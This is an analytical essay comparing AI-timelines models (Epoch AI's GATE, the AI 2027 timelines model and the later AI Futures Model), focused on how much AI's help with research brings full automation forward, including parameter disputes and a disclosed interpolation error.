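Neither AI workers nor the share of tasks automated appears in these equations. If AI learns to do half of all research tasks and the planner spends the same amount on research, software improves at the same rate as before. Automation can speed up research only by raising research spending, either because the economy is larger or because the planner has a reason to spend a larger share of it on research.

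Epoch AI deliberately measures research in dollars, which avoids having to track human and AI labour separately. The *GATE* paper defends this choice partly by arguing that money becomes a better measure as research relies less on people.

AI contributes to research in GATE only indirectly, because AI workers produce some of the output that research uses up. The 0.35 in λ reflects a scarcity of researchers that AI would relieve. If AI could do the research, extra money would buy proportionally more of it, and λ would rise towards 0.4. At 0.4, doubling spending would speed up progress by 32%. A user can raise λ for a whole run, but λ can't rise during the run as AI takes over research.

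GATE's tasks cover the whole economy, its experiments use no compute, and its research input is a sum of money. The AI Futures Project describes GATE and Davidson's model together, as models that split AI research into many tasks and calculate research input from the share automated, the compute for experiments and the compute for running AI. That is accurate only for Davidson's model. The project's description of the later steps is accurate for both: research input raises software efficiency with diminishing returns, and software efficiency multiplies compute. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which presents a model without an economy, describes GATE more accurately, as a model of how AI's effects on the wider economy feed back into AI progress.

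In *Comments from Ryan*, a review for Epoch AI, Ryan Greenblatt says he couldn't tell how GATE accounts for more capable AI speeding up research. He suspects that its assumptions effectively ignore AI that is faster or better than people, which he calls a fatal omission. He thinks GATE improves on earlier models in one respect, which is how it models money earned from automation paying for new chip factories.

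The model's behaviour fits this reading of the equations. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) argues that software in GATE could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the economy grew absurdly fast, such as by more than 1,000% a year. In models where AI does the research itself, software can improve that fast while the economy barely changes.

### How strong the investment channel is

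In GATE, the effect of AI's help depends first on how much partial automation adds to output. The table shows the largest factor by which automating half of all tasks can multiply the economy's labour output, assuming unlimited AI labour on those tasks. It covers GATE's default value for the substitution parameter and the two ends of the permitted range.

| Substitution parameter | Workers move to the remaining tasks | Workers cannot move |
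|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 64 | 32 |
| −0.65 (default) | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| −5 | 2.3 | 1.15 |

In GATE's default case, labour output rises 5.8-fold. If ordinary capital grows to match and the planner keeps spending the same share of output on research, research spending also rises 5.8-fold, but software progress speeds up by only 28%. In Davidson's model, by contrast, unlimited AI labour on half of research tasks makes research about four times as fast, after the parallelisation penalty but before any limits from capital.

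More money has a larger effect on the chip stock. If spending on chips is permanently 5.8 times as high, the stock eventually becomes 5.8 times as large, but this happens slowly because rapid expansion is costly. The increase is about three quarters of an order of magnitude, while the default run has to cover more than eight orders of magnitude.

The paper and the online documentation also give different values for φ, which measures how fast research gets harder. The paper sets φ for software at 0.32. Epoch AI's documentation gives the ratio λ/φ as 1.25, which implies a φ of about 0.11 with λ at 0.14. Ignoring the ceiling, permanently doubling research spending eventually makes software 1.35 times as efficient as it would otherwise have been under the paper's values, and 2.4 times under the documentation's. Estimating the strength of the feedback requires knowing which values the playground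 uses.

Golub questions the fixed substitution parameter. An AI that makes experienced workers more productive today might supervise or replace them later, so the relationship between human and AI work is likely to change during the period GATE covers. If AI became easier to substitute for people as it improved, partial automation would add little to output at first and much more toward the end.

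### Spending ahead of automation

Most of the early rise in AI investment in GATE comes from the expected value of future automation, not from what AI has already produced. In the default run, the planner immediately puts 24% of world output into AI, about $25 trillion in 2025. World wages total around $50 trillion a year, and AI could eventually do all of that work, so automating it even slightly sooner is worth a great deal. Much of the money goes to chips. Epoch AI's *GATE: Modeling the trajectory of AI and automation* (2025), the article that launched the model, reports investment in computing of more than 10% of world output, roughly 50 times the actual level at the time.

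A planner who expects full automation would make much of this investment even if partly capable AI produced nothing. That spending therefore belongs in both the feedback-off run and the ordinary one, as does the spending of investors who "wake up" in Davidson's model.

### What "feedback off" can mean

AI does no research in GATE, so switching off its help with research would change nothing. A modeller could instead switch off the investment channel, so that AI still automates tasks but the planner cannot spend the extra output on chips or research. The difference between the dates of full automation with and without this channel would measure only the economic part of the feedback.

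The playground has no such switch, but two settings come close. One is the FLOP gap fraction, which is the effective FLOP gap divided by the whole distance from the 2025 training run to full automation. Its default is 0.55. At zero, AI could do nothing beyond its initial 10% of tasks until it could do everything, so partial automation would add almost nothing to output. But the recommended range is only 0.4 to 0.8, and Epoch AI warns that lower values make automation too abrupt for the program to handle well.

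The other approximation stays within the permitted ranges. With the substitution parameter at −5 and workers unable to change tasks, automating half of all tasks raises labour output by at most 15%, as the table shows, and automating 90% raises it by at most 58%. AI's capabilities would still grow with effective compute, but there would be little extra output to reinvest. This is probably the closest a user of the playground could get to a run without feedback.

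Both approximations also change the planner's incentives. If partly capable AI earns almost nothing, nearly all the reward comes at full automation. The planner might then invest less because the wait is longer, or more because full automation is worth so much. A clean comparison would remove only the extra money and keep the original incentives.

Small differences would be hard to trust anyway. The simulation runs in one-year steps, so it can't measure a saving of a few months. Epoch AI also warns that some results may come from failures of the optimiser, and suggests changing the inputs slightly to see whether a surprising result still appears.

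In its paper, documentation and articles on GATE, Epoch AI reports no run that isolates the feedback from partial automation, so there is no GATE estimate of how many years this feedback brings full automation forward. Under the model's equations, it should bring full automation forward, because extra output lets the planner spend more on chips and research without cutting consumption.

GATE's results don't show by how many years partial automation brings forward full automation. AI's later contribution may matter little, because extra money speeds up research only a little and the planner invests heavily before AI has added anything. But AI investment that already takes a quarter of world output can't outgrow the economy for long, so the later stages might slow down considerably without the growth that AI provides. The model also leaves out AI doing research, and adding it would make the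 saving larger.

### The default date

According to the AI Futures Project, GATE with its median parameters gives 2034 as the date of artificial general intelligence, which in GATE corresponds to AI that can do all tasks. Epoch AI says in its launch article only that, even under conservative assumptions, the world can gather enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. It describes GATE's results as conditional on the inputs, not as its own forecasts.

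The 2034 date depends on the world having put a quarter of its output into AI in 2025, which did not happen. The default run also has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call "far too aggressive to be plausible".

Other defaults make the date too late. Software efficiency initially doubles every 16 months, much slower than the recent estimate of 4.5 months used by Chan and colleagues. The compute requirement also seems to omit five years of algorithmic progress, because Cotra's figure is based on 2020 algorithms but GATE measures effective compute relative to 2025 algorithms. At the rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year that Epoch AI cites for language models, that progress would reduce the requirement by about two orders of magnitude.

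These errors push in opposite directions and may not cancel. Epoch AI considers the compute requirement, the FLOP gap fraction and the returns to research the most important inputs, and all three are very uncertain. The permitted range for the compute requirement alone covers eight orders of magnitude.

### Optional settings that slow the model down

Epoch AI added three optional settings to make the results less extreme. All three should delay full automation, but they act on different parts of the loop.

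The first is a "research wedge". Companies that pay for research capture only part of its benefits, because competitors copy the results, so they invest less than a planner who counts everyone's benefits. At the wedge's default value of 8, the planner treats each research dollar as an eighth of a dollar, which reduces research and delays full automation. The wedge has little effect on total investment, however. AI investment in 2025 barely changed when Potlogea and Ho set the wedge to 10.

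Investor uncertainty matters more. The user can make the planner doubt that full automation is possible, for example by giving even odds that automation will stop at 30% of tasks or continue to 100%. The planner then invests more cautiously until AI passes 30%, which removes the doubt. Adding this uncertainty to the wedge cuts initial AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%.

With uncertainty switched on, partial automation can also bring full automation forward by raising investment. Once AI passes 30% automation, the planner learns that full automation is achievable and invests more. A run with the feedback switched off would have to specify whether the planner still learns from AI's progress, because withholding only the extra output would leave this effect in place.

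The labour setting stops workers from moving from automated tasks to the remaining ones. Of the three settings, it weakens the investment feedback most directly. With half of tasks automated, it halves the most that unlimited AI labour can add, from 5.8 to 2.9 times the original labour output. Lower output leaves less to invest, which should delay full automation, although the planner could offset some of this by investing a larger share of output.

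Potlogea and Ho compare the default run with one that uses all three settings. In the slower run, the economy grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, while in the default run growth may exceed 20% when AI can do only 30%. They don't give the date of full automation in either run. The difference between those dates wouldn't show how many years partial automation brings full automation forward, because the settings also reduce investment that doesn't depend on AI's earlier output. The slower run is also harder to compute reliably. GATE has more than forty parameters, and the optional settings can make it especially unstable, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026).

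Golub recommends studying such departures from the planner's choices in much more depth, because small changes in investment build up over time and could have large effects on timelines. He also doubts that all the departures reduce investment. Companies competing for a market that one of them might dominate could spend more on research than the planner would, and governments could subsidise research. Either would bring full automation forward.

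## The AI 2027 timelines model of April 2025

*AI 2027* is a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which a fictional company automates coding in March 2027 and the rest of AI research soon after. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) presents the timelines model behind the scenario and estimates when coding will actually be automated. Unlike GATE, this model has AI speed up research directly and leaves out the world economy.

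The model's endpoint is the superhuman coder, an AI system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, 30 times as fast and far more cheaply. The company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers. Coding here includes implementing experiments but not deciding which ones are worth running, so full automation covers much less than in Davidson's model.

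### Measuring the distance in 2024 months

The model has two versions. One extends the trend in AI's time horizon, which METR defines as the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that AI can complete at a given success rate. In early 2025 the horizon was 15 minutes at 80% success, and the forecasters assume that it doubles every 4.5 months. In some simulations each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Jurkovic's median estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder needs is six weeks of work, while Lifland's is ten years, partly because METR's tasks are tidier than real ones. Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder in this version is August 2027.

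Lifland gives much more weight to the other version, which starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. The forecasters estimate when AI will match the best humans on these tasks, and then how much more progress is needed to reach a superhuman coder. Lifland allows 18 months for AI to handle longer tasks, six for it to work without aids such as ready-made tests, about seven for it to become fast and cheap enough, and nearly twelve for all the other gaps. The median date for a superhuman coder in this version was December 2028.

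The gaps are measured in months of progress at the 2024 pace, which may pass faster or slower on the calendar. Lifland's median gaps add up to about 42 months. This is roughly how long humans alone would take to get from RE-Bench to the superhuman coder, although progress in 2024 already included a little help from AI. Jurkovic's gaps add up to 33 months, and the professional forecasters' gaps add up to 75. The simulated totals tend to be longer than these sums, because each estimate has a long upper tail.

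### How AI's help enters

The model represents AI's help with research as a single number, the AI R&D progress multiplier. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* defines it as how many times faster algorithmic progress is with AI's help than with humans alone. The multiplier starts at around 1.1, because Jurkovic guessed that the chatbots and coding assistants of 2022 to 2024 made algorithms improve 3% to 30% faster. Lifland's median estimate of the multiplier when the superhuman coder arrives is 8.5, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 40, and Jurkovic's is 5.5.

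Between those points, the multiplier rises exponentially with the share of the distance covered. The simulation recalculates the pace each day:

pace of AI progress = (multiplier + pace of compute growth) / 2

The model measures both terms relative to their 2024 pace, which it sets to 1. They have equal weight because the forecasters attribute half of AI progress in 2024 to better algorithms and half to more compute. AI's help doesn't speed up compute growth, so a multiplier of 8.5 on algorithmic progress makes overall progress 4.75 times as fast. The same rule applies in the *AI 2027* scenario, where algorithms improve ten times as fast as normal by June 2027 but overall progress is only about five times as fast.

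Progress in the model also slows if the superhuman coder arrives late. The forecasters halve the human-driven pace of algorithmic progress from about 2028 and the pace of compute growth from 2029, because companies can't keep expanding their workforces and budgets at recent rates. AI partly makes up for the missing human effort. If the multiplier is 3, for example, the slowdown in human research cuts it to about 1.9 instead of halving it to 1.5. The slowdown therefore affects a run without AI's help more than an ordinary run.

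### The runs without AI's help

After the launch, readers of the forecast argued online about how much the multiplier mattered. One considered it decisive. Another guessed that AI's help made the superhuman coder arrive about 1.5 times as fast, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2. On that guess, removing the help would move Lifland's median from about the start of 2029 to about the start of 2031. The same commenter then ran the code without the speed-ups and got March 2031.

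The starting date matches only one launch version, the RE-Bench version with Lifland's inputs, whose median was December 2028. In that version, then, AI's help brought the superhuman coder forward by about 27 months. The wait from the launch in April 2025 was 3.7 years with AI's help and 5.9 years without it, or 1.6 times as long.

A computational physicist who writes as titotal ran the original RE-Bench version with Lifland's inputs and found a larger effect. Removing the speed-ups delayed the median by four years.

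The slowdown after 2028 could explain the difference between the commenter's result and titotal's. Suppose AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench in November 2026, and closing the remaining gaps would take 48 months at the 2024 pace. With AI's help, the superhuman coder arrives around December 2028, the same as the model's median. Without help, it arrives in November 2030 if progress continues at the 2024 pace, and in September 2032 if that pace halves at the start of 2029. The 2030 date is close to the commenter's result, and the 2032 date to titotal's. If so, titotal's run is more faithful to the model, because removing AI's help shouldn't also remove the slowdown, which is part of the model.

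Neither run removes all of AI's help. Each forecaster chose the RE-Bench date directly, so switching off the multiplier doesn't change it, even though AI presumably speeds up progress up to that date too. The model also assumes that by the time AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, the time horizon doubles about every three months instead of every 4.5. A participant in the launch discussion thought that this and similar assumptions also rested on the same intuition about AI improving AI. The reply was that changing the doubling time would make little difference, because most of the time in this version comes from other gaps. That is only just true of Lifland's medians, since the gap for longer tasks accounts for 18 of the 42 months.

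In an appendix from May 2025, Lifland charts the forecasts of both versions with and without the multiplier, and describes the multiplier as important in both. In the time-horizon version, the number of years the multiplier saves also depends on whether longer horizons get easier to reach. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months at the 2024 pace, whatever its starting length.

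With Lifland's median inputs, the time horizon takes about 73 months to grow from 15 minutes to ten years if the doubling time stays constant, and 37 months if it shrinks. The multiplier, as coded, cuts either period by almost half, which saves nearly three years in the first case and about a year and a half in the second. Assuming that the doubling time shrinks therefore halves the saving, even though that assumption concerns the difficulty of long tasks and not how much AI helps researchers.

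### The interpolation error

In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed that their code had overstated the multiplier at every point between its starting and final values. They had meant to interpolate only the part that AI adds, the multiplier minus one. If the multiplier goes from 1.1 to 8.5, this part grows from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway along an exponential path it is the square root of 0.1 × 7.5, or 0.87, so the multiplier should be 1.87. The code interpolated the whole multiplier instead and got the square root of 1.1 × 8.5, or 3.06. After averaging with compute, this made AI progress at the halfway point twice as fast as in 2024, instead of 1.4 times as fast.

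The forecasters estimate that the error made their median about nine months too early. It affected only the run in which AI speeds up research, because the run without that speedup uses no multiplier. Correcting the error therefore reduces the commenter's estimate of the time saved from 27 months to about 18.

The table shows the results of both formulas for a gap that would take 60 months to close at the 2024 pace. Both calculations start from a multiplier of 1.1 and ignore the slowdown after 2028.

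| Multiplier at the superhuman coder | Months saved, as coded | Months saved, as intended |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 9 |
| 4 | 21 | 15 |
| 5.5 (Jurkovic's median) | 24 | 18 |
| 8.5 (Lifland's median) | 29 | 21 |

With the intended formula, most of the speedup from AI comes near the end of the gap, so a final multiplier of 8.5 shortens the gap by only about a third. The size of the gap matters at least as much as the multiplier. Jurkovic's gap of 33 months and multiplier of 5.5 give a saving of about ten months. The professional forecasters' gap of 75 months would shrink by 26 months with Lifland's multiplier.

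### Running the formula backwards

Titotal had criticised the same formula in mid-2025, before the forecasters disclosed the error. If the multiplier follows a smooth path into the future, that path should also roughly describe the recent past. Titotal extended it back to 2022 and found that it implied AI progress had sped up by 66% since then. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. Titotal calculated that the formula would fit this estimate only if the multiplier at the superhuman coder milestone were as low as 1.17.

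Lifland replied for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo, another author of AI 2027, that they hadn't had time to examine this part of the critique closely, and that it mostly concerned the original version of the model, which Lifland had by then revised. They thought the overall effect of AI's help looked reasonable. They also paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes elsewhere in the forecast and its publicity.

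The December correction resolved most of the objection. Under the intended formula, AI's contribution approaches zero and the multiplier approaches 1 at earlier dates. A multiplier of 1.1 today then implies a speed-up since 2022 of at most 10%, which is within Jurkovic's range. The backward test had therefore found a real fault in the code, but a large multiplier when the superhuman coder arrives is compatible with a small one now.

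Titotal also objected that the forecasters gave little justification for the shape of the path. This criticism is still valid, because the two ends are guesses and the data provide almost no evidence about how the multiplier gets from one to the other. Both formulas start and finish at the same values, so the gap between the two columns of the table shows how much the path matters. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that more empirical testing would be good but said it wasn't yet feasible for a model that included all the important factors.

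They did accept a related point about presentation. The forecast calls growth in the time horizon "exponential" in some of its simulations, but the multiplier applies to those simulations too, so their growth is faster than exponential once AI speeds up research. A reader who compares the label with METR's straight-line trend will underestimate how much acceleration the model assumes.

### A speed-up that never wears off

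The April model's second flaw is that it mostly ignores diminishing returns. It applies the multiplier directly to the pace of algorithmic progress. If AI doubles that pace for five years, software makes ten years of human-only progress in that time, and it gains another year on the human-only path for each further year the pace stays doubled.

In May 2025 Lifland adopted Davidson's treatment of diminishing returns, in which a lasting doubling of research effort produces only a limited lead.

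This change delayed the median by 13 months in the time-horizon version and by eight months in the RE-Bench version, more than any other change in the update. After this and the other revisions, including slower growth in the research workforce, Lifland's medians were February 2029 and March 2030.

Subtracting both corrections from the commenter's 27 months would leave a saving of about ten months, and subtracting them from titotal's four years would leave about two and a half years. These figures are rough because the corrections overlap, since an overstated multiplier distorts the result less once returns diminish, and because the new treatment of research also changes the run without AI's help.

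The AI Futures Project came to a similar view of its earlier work. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduces the successor model, reports that the new model predicts full automation of coding three to five years later than the April model did, mostly because it models AI's help with research better. Some of that delay probably has another source, since removing AI's help from the April model altogether delayed the median by only two to four years, and the new model still includes that help.

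### The dispute over Amdahl's law

The essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* challenges the size of the multipliers. It focuses mainly on the period after the superhuman coder, when AI in the scenario's takeoff model speeds up research 25-fold, then 250-fold and eventually 2,000-fold. Speed-ups that large are possible only if AI accelerates almost every part of the work. The essay lists activities that might be hard to speed up, such as cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and judging the quality of answers to subjective questions.

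The AI 2027 team had already offered a counterexample. In it, an AI is superb at choosing experiments but doesn't speed up their implementation, which takes half of researchers' time. Progress can still more than double if the AI chooses much better experiments, because researchers learn more from each one, even though Amdahl's law seems to limit the gain to a factor of two.

The essay's answer is that progress isn't simply the product of two such factors, and that choosing experiments well is an advanced skill, likely to emerge long after the ability to implement them. The point about timing is strongest for the period before the superhuman coder, when AI may write code very quickly but still have poor judgement about what to test, so better choices can't yet make up for the other bottlenecks.

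Another commenter on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* argued that the scenario's definitions exclude bottlenecks at the later stages. The milestone after the superhuman coder is an AI that can do the whole job of the best human researcher, only faster, so no essential task is left to be done at human speed. One of AI 2027's authors endorsed this argument and said the analysis took bottlenecks into account.

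The essay's writer conceded that the objection had depended largely on a misunderstanding of the milestones. The remaining, narrower disagreement was that either human researchers would need longer than AI 2027 assumes to get from the superhuman coder to the full AI researcher, or the superhuman coder would speed up research by less than it assumes.

A smaller speed-up from the superhuman coder would reduce the years saved before it arrives, because the multiplier rises towards that value throughout the period. The commenter who defended the milestones accepted that hard-to-automate tasks could limit this speed-up, but doubted that this would change the overall result much. Taken strictly, Amdahl's law allows a multiplier of 8.5 only if coding makes up at least 88% of research. If coding makes up half, the limit is 2, and the saving on a 60-month gap falls from 21 months to nine. This removes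 more than half of the saving, but 12 months is small compared with the uncertainty about when the superhuman coder will arrive, for which Lifland's 80% interval in the RE-Bench version ran from December 2025 to beyond 2050.

A multiplier of 8.5 probably includes gains from more than fast coding. Lifland and Jurkovic expect the first superhuman coder to have at least the research taste of a typical researcher at a leading company, although their definition doesn't require it, and they suggest in a footnote that its taste would be at roughly the 80th percentile. The story in *AI 2027* has a smaller speedup from coding alone. Its fictional company gets the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders, each working at 30 times normal speed, but its algorithms improve only four times as fast because of bottlenecks and diminishing returns to coding labour.

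The essay also cites Hofstadter's law, the joke that things always take longer than expected, even when people allow for this. The commenter replied that this would lengthen the human-only time but not change the ratio between human and AI-assisted research. If every gap were twice as long, AI's help would therefore save twice as many years.

Both sides paid less attention to experiment compute, which the same commenter considered the more serious limit. The commenter thought much better research taste and flawless implementation could together make a fixed amount of compute more than 100 times as useful, but a superhuman coder need not have such taste. Lifland and Jurkovic allow for the compute limit when estimating the effect of earlier systems. They guess that AI that makes researchers 50% more productive might speed up algorithmic progress by only 15%. Redwood Research's preferred exponents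 would give about 25%.

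## The AI Futures Model, December 2025 to August 2026

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its April model with the AI Futures Model, a single simulation that runs from today's AI to the full automation of AI research and beyond. In the April model, the forecasters chose by hand how much AI would speed up research once it could do all the coding. The new simulation calculates the speed-up from how much coding AI can do, how many experiments the company can run and how well AI chooses them.

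Two of the model's milestones count as full automation, but they cover different work. One is the automated coder. To define it, the AI Futures Project imagines a present-day company that removes all its human coders and gives the AI 5% of its computing power. The AI qualifies if the company progresses as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. This standard is lower than the one for the April model's superhuman coder, so the automated coder should arrive somewhat earlier.

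The other milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, which can do all of the company's research on AI software. Besides being able to code, it needs research taste as good as the best human researcher's. Research taste is skill in choosing research directions and experiments and in learning from the results.

In this model, AI can bring full automation forward only by speeding up software research. Davidson's estimate of six years also includes the effects of AI speeding up chip design and enlarging the economy.

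### The loop, step by step

At each moment in the simulation, the level of effective compute determines the share of coding tasks that AI can do. The share rises along an S-shaped curve. The forecasters let the curve level off above 100%, because if it levelled off at exactly 100%, people would always do some coding better than AI.

A task-based production function then combines the work of people and AI into total coding labour. At the start of 2026, the forecasters' median estimate was that AI helped a leading company as much as having 1.6 times as many software engineers would. This is a parallel uplift. In the model, the equivalent serial uplift is roughly the square root of this, or 1.3.

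Coding labour and experiment compute together determine experiment throughput, the number of experiments the company completes in a given time. Each further gain in coding raises throughput by less, because finished code has to wait for chips to run on.

In the model, research taste multiplies throughput. AI replaces every researcher whose taste is worse than its own, and the company's taste is the average across people and AI. Suppose five researchers get 0.5, 0.7, 1, 1.5 and 4 units of progress out of each experiment. AI that matches the middle researcher replaces the two below and raises the average by only 10%, while AI that matches the best researcher multiplies it by 2.6. AI's taste therefore adds little until it is better than that of most of the staff. A real company might gain sooner by letting whoever has the best judgement choose more of the experiments. The modellers had planned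 to replace the average with something more realistic but ran out of time.

The model multiplies throughput by taste to get research effort, which improves software efficiency through an equation of the same form as Chan and colleagues', with λ = 1. It then multiplies software efficiency by training compute to get the new level of effective compute, and the loop starts again.

With Lifland's median inputs from December, β is about 0.315, so each time software efficiency doubles, keeping up the same pace takes about 24% more research effort. If software efficiency would otherwise double every 4.5 months and AI permanently doubles research effort, then after a year software is about seven months ahead of where it would have been, and the lead never exceeds 14 months. The limit was about six months with Chan and colleagues' estimates, but Chan and colleagues measure research effort before any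 bottlenecks, so effort is easier to double in their equation.

AI's research taste also improves as effective compute grows, by about 19% per doubling at the same inputs. Once AI does all the research, this nearly makes up for the 24%. If only taste improved, each doubling of AI's uplift would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, each doubling would take less time than the last, and progress would accelerate without extra chips.

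### Converting dates into effective compute

To forecast a date, the model requires an estimate of how much effective compute an automated coder needs. In December the forecasters got this estimate by extending METR's time-horizon trend to the horizon they guessed an automated coder would need. Kokotajlo's guess was three years of work at 80% success.

METR's trend relates time horizons to calendar dates, but the model needs to relate them to effective compute. To convert between the two, the forecasters simulated a "human-only" trajectory, in which people do all the research, and noted how much effective compute it reached by each date. They used this trajectory only to calibrate the model. Despite its name, it isn't the run with feedback turned off that would show how many years AI saves.

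The conversion works well as long as AI gives researchers hardly any help. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project judged this condition "increasingly false" and corrected the method.

For example, suppose that people alone would raise effective compute tenfold a year, that AI's help makes progress 1.2 times as fast, and that the time horizon doubles three times a year. Those three doublings take 1.2 orders of magnitude of effective compute, but the old method counts only the one order of magnitude that people would have added alone. If an automated coder needs twelve more doublings, the old method therefore requires four more orders of magnitude instead of 4.8. The simulation then adds these four at the faster, AI-assisted pace. Because AI's help both lowers the requirement and speeds up progress towards it, it is counted twice, and the automated coder arrives after 3.3 years instead of four.

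The same mistake understates how much time AI saves. In the example, the old method implies that people would need four years without AI and that AI would save eight months. After the correction, people would need 4.8 years without AI, and AI would save almost ten months.

### Why the saving is larger for research than for coding

The AI Futures Project gave no date for a run with the feedback turned off, either when it introduced the model or with its April and August updates, so there is no published figure for the years saved at either milestone. It is still possible to tell which milestone has the larger saving.

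AI brings the superhuman AI researcher forward by the time it saves before the automated coder plus the time it saves between the two milestones. Suppose people alone would need four years to reach the automated coder and another four to reach the superhuman AI researcher. If AI makes progress 1.3 times as fast on average in the first period, the automated coder arrives 11 months early. If AI then makes progress three times as fast on average, the second period takes 16 months, and the superhuman AI researcher arrives about three years and seven months early. These speeds are illustrative, but the model does make AI's help stronger in the second period, because AI then does all the coding and its taste is approaching that of the best researchers, the level at which taste starts to matter.

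The second saving would be small if the two milestones were close together. If AI already has good research taste when it masters coding, people working without its help would also have little left to do. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which tests AI's research taste, suggest that the milestones might be close. On tasks with checkable answers, Anthropic's Opus 5 did about as well as human experts. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasts in August, took the results as a reason to expect the automated coder sooner as well.

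The second saving is also somewhat smaller in the August version because it simulates the training of new AI models. Earlier versions let a better algorithm raise AI's abilities immediately, but a company has to train a new model before it benefits. This delay makes very fast progress after the automated coder less likely. It matters most when AI is improving quickly, so it should reduce the saving at the superhuman AI researcher more than at the automated coder.

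### Five years later than the April model

With Lifland's median inputs, the time-horizon version of the April model predicts a superhuman coder in January 2027. The AI Futures Model predicts one in December 2031. Both dates assume that longer time horizons get easier to reach. If they don't, the April model's date moves to September 2028 and the difference shrinks to a little over three years.

The AI Futures Project divides the five-year delay among four changes.

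| Change from the April model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Weaker help from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| New estimates of the inputs, mainly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and human staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute as a limit on research | 1 year |

AI helps less in the new model, partly because of diminishing returns and partly because AI provides less uplift on the way to the superhuman coder. The interpolation error in the April code accounts for about half of the difference in uplift. The rest arises because even the path the forecasters intended in April had a more optimistic shape than the new model's path.

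The two years in the first row are the difference between two estimates of the time AI saves, one under the old treatment of AI's help and one under the new. This difference alone doesn't show how much time AI saves. The estimates could be three years and one year, or six years and four.

Weakening AI's help in the April model could not have caused the two-year delay by itself. In the version that gives January 2027, that help saved only about a year and a half, so the superhuman coder would have arrived in about spring 2028 without it. The forecasters probably measured this change with some of the others already in place. Slower growth and higher requirements make the superhuman coder take longer to reach, so the same help saves more time. Making the changes in a different order would probably divide the five years differently.

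The superhuman coder arrives more than three years later in the new model with AI's help than in the April model without it, so much of the delay comes from causes other than the feedback. Slower growth in compute and staff, for example, would delay the superhuman coder even with the feedback turned off. Limited experiment compute adds to the delay both directly, by holding back human researchers, and through the feedback, by making AI's coding less useful.

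The AI Futures Project says its improvements to the modelling changed its forecast more than new evidence did. The accuracy of the December dates therefore depended heavily on whether the new way of modelling AI's help with research was right.

### Earlier dates in 2026

In December Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder was late 2029. Lifland's was early 2032, more than a year later than his simulations gave, because he allowed for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved Kokotajlo's date to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030.

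The main reason was faster progress in coding. The forecasters had estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo cut his estimate to 4 months and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon an automated coder needs from three years to one, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at his new rate.

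Neither revision means that AI saves more time. A lower requirement also shortens the time human researchers would need without AI. A faster trend could come from AI's help or from larger budgets. In December, Kokotajlo thought the most likely cause was that companies had sharply increased reinforcement learning since 2024, which they could not keep increasing at the same rate.

Another weakness of the time-horizon method was that the predicted date depended heavily on how the trend continued. When Kokotajlo assumed in December that each doubling would take as long as the last, the predicted date for the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. With a constant doubling time of about four months, the date was 2030.

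In August the forecasters added two other ways to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder requires. In one, they guess how much revenue a company with an automated coder would have and convert that into a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They base the conversion on the leading AI developer's revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The index has been rising by about 15 points a year.

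The method the forecasters trust most uses coding uplift. They estimate today's uplift and how fast it is growing, then fit the model's automation curve to both. The fitted curve gives the effective compute needed to automate all coding. One advantage over using time horizons is that the forecasters are much surer how much uplift an automated coder would provide than what time horizon it would need.

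All three methods gave similar dates, which made the forecasters slightly more confident. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results first, but Lifland saw the results of a simplified uplift calculation before choosing his uplift inputs. The methods also share the same simulation of research, so an error in how it treats AI's help would affect all three.

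The August medians for the automated coder were slightly earlier than the April medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030. Halstead gave a 60% chance that the automated coder would arrive by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave even odds that the superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. These forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible.

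### Extrapolating the coding uplift

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also presents a calculation simple enough to do by hand. It assumes that uplift minus one, the part of coding output that AI adds, grows exponentially.

Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI now makes coding twice as fast (an uplift of 2), that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. That is about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028.

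The uplift is as high as 20 when AI only matches the human coding staff because it measures what people and AI achieve together, and by then people can concentrate on the few tasks AI does worst. The full model's median uplift at this point is 32. Kokotajlo uses a lower number because the full model doesn't allow for AI doing some coding tasks less efficiently than people.

The result is most sensitive to the doubling time and today's uplift. Raising the endpoint from 20 to 32 lengthens the wait from 21 months to 25. The wait is 26 months if AI makes coding only 1.5 times as fast today, and almost four years if the uplift is 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift in April. Combining that figure with a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the forecasters derived from the company's surveys, gives a wait of about nine months.

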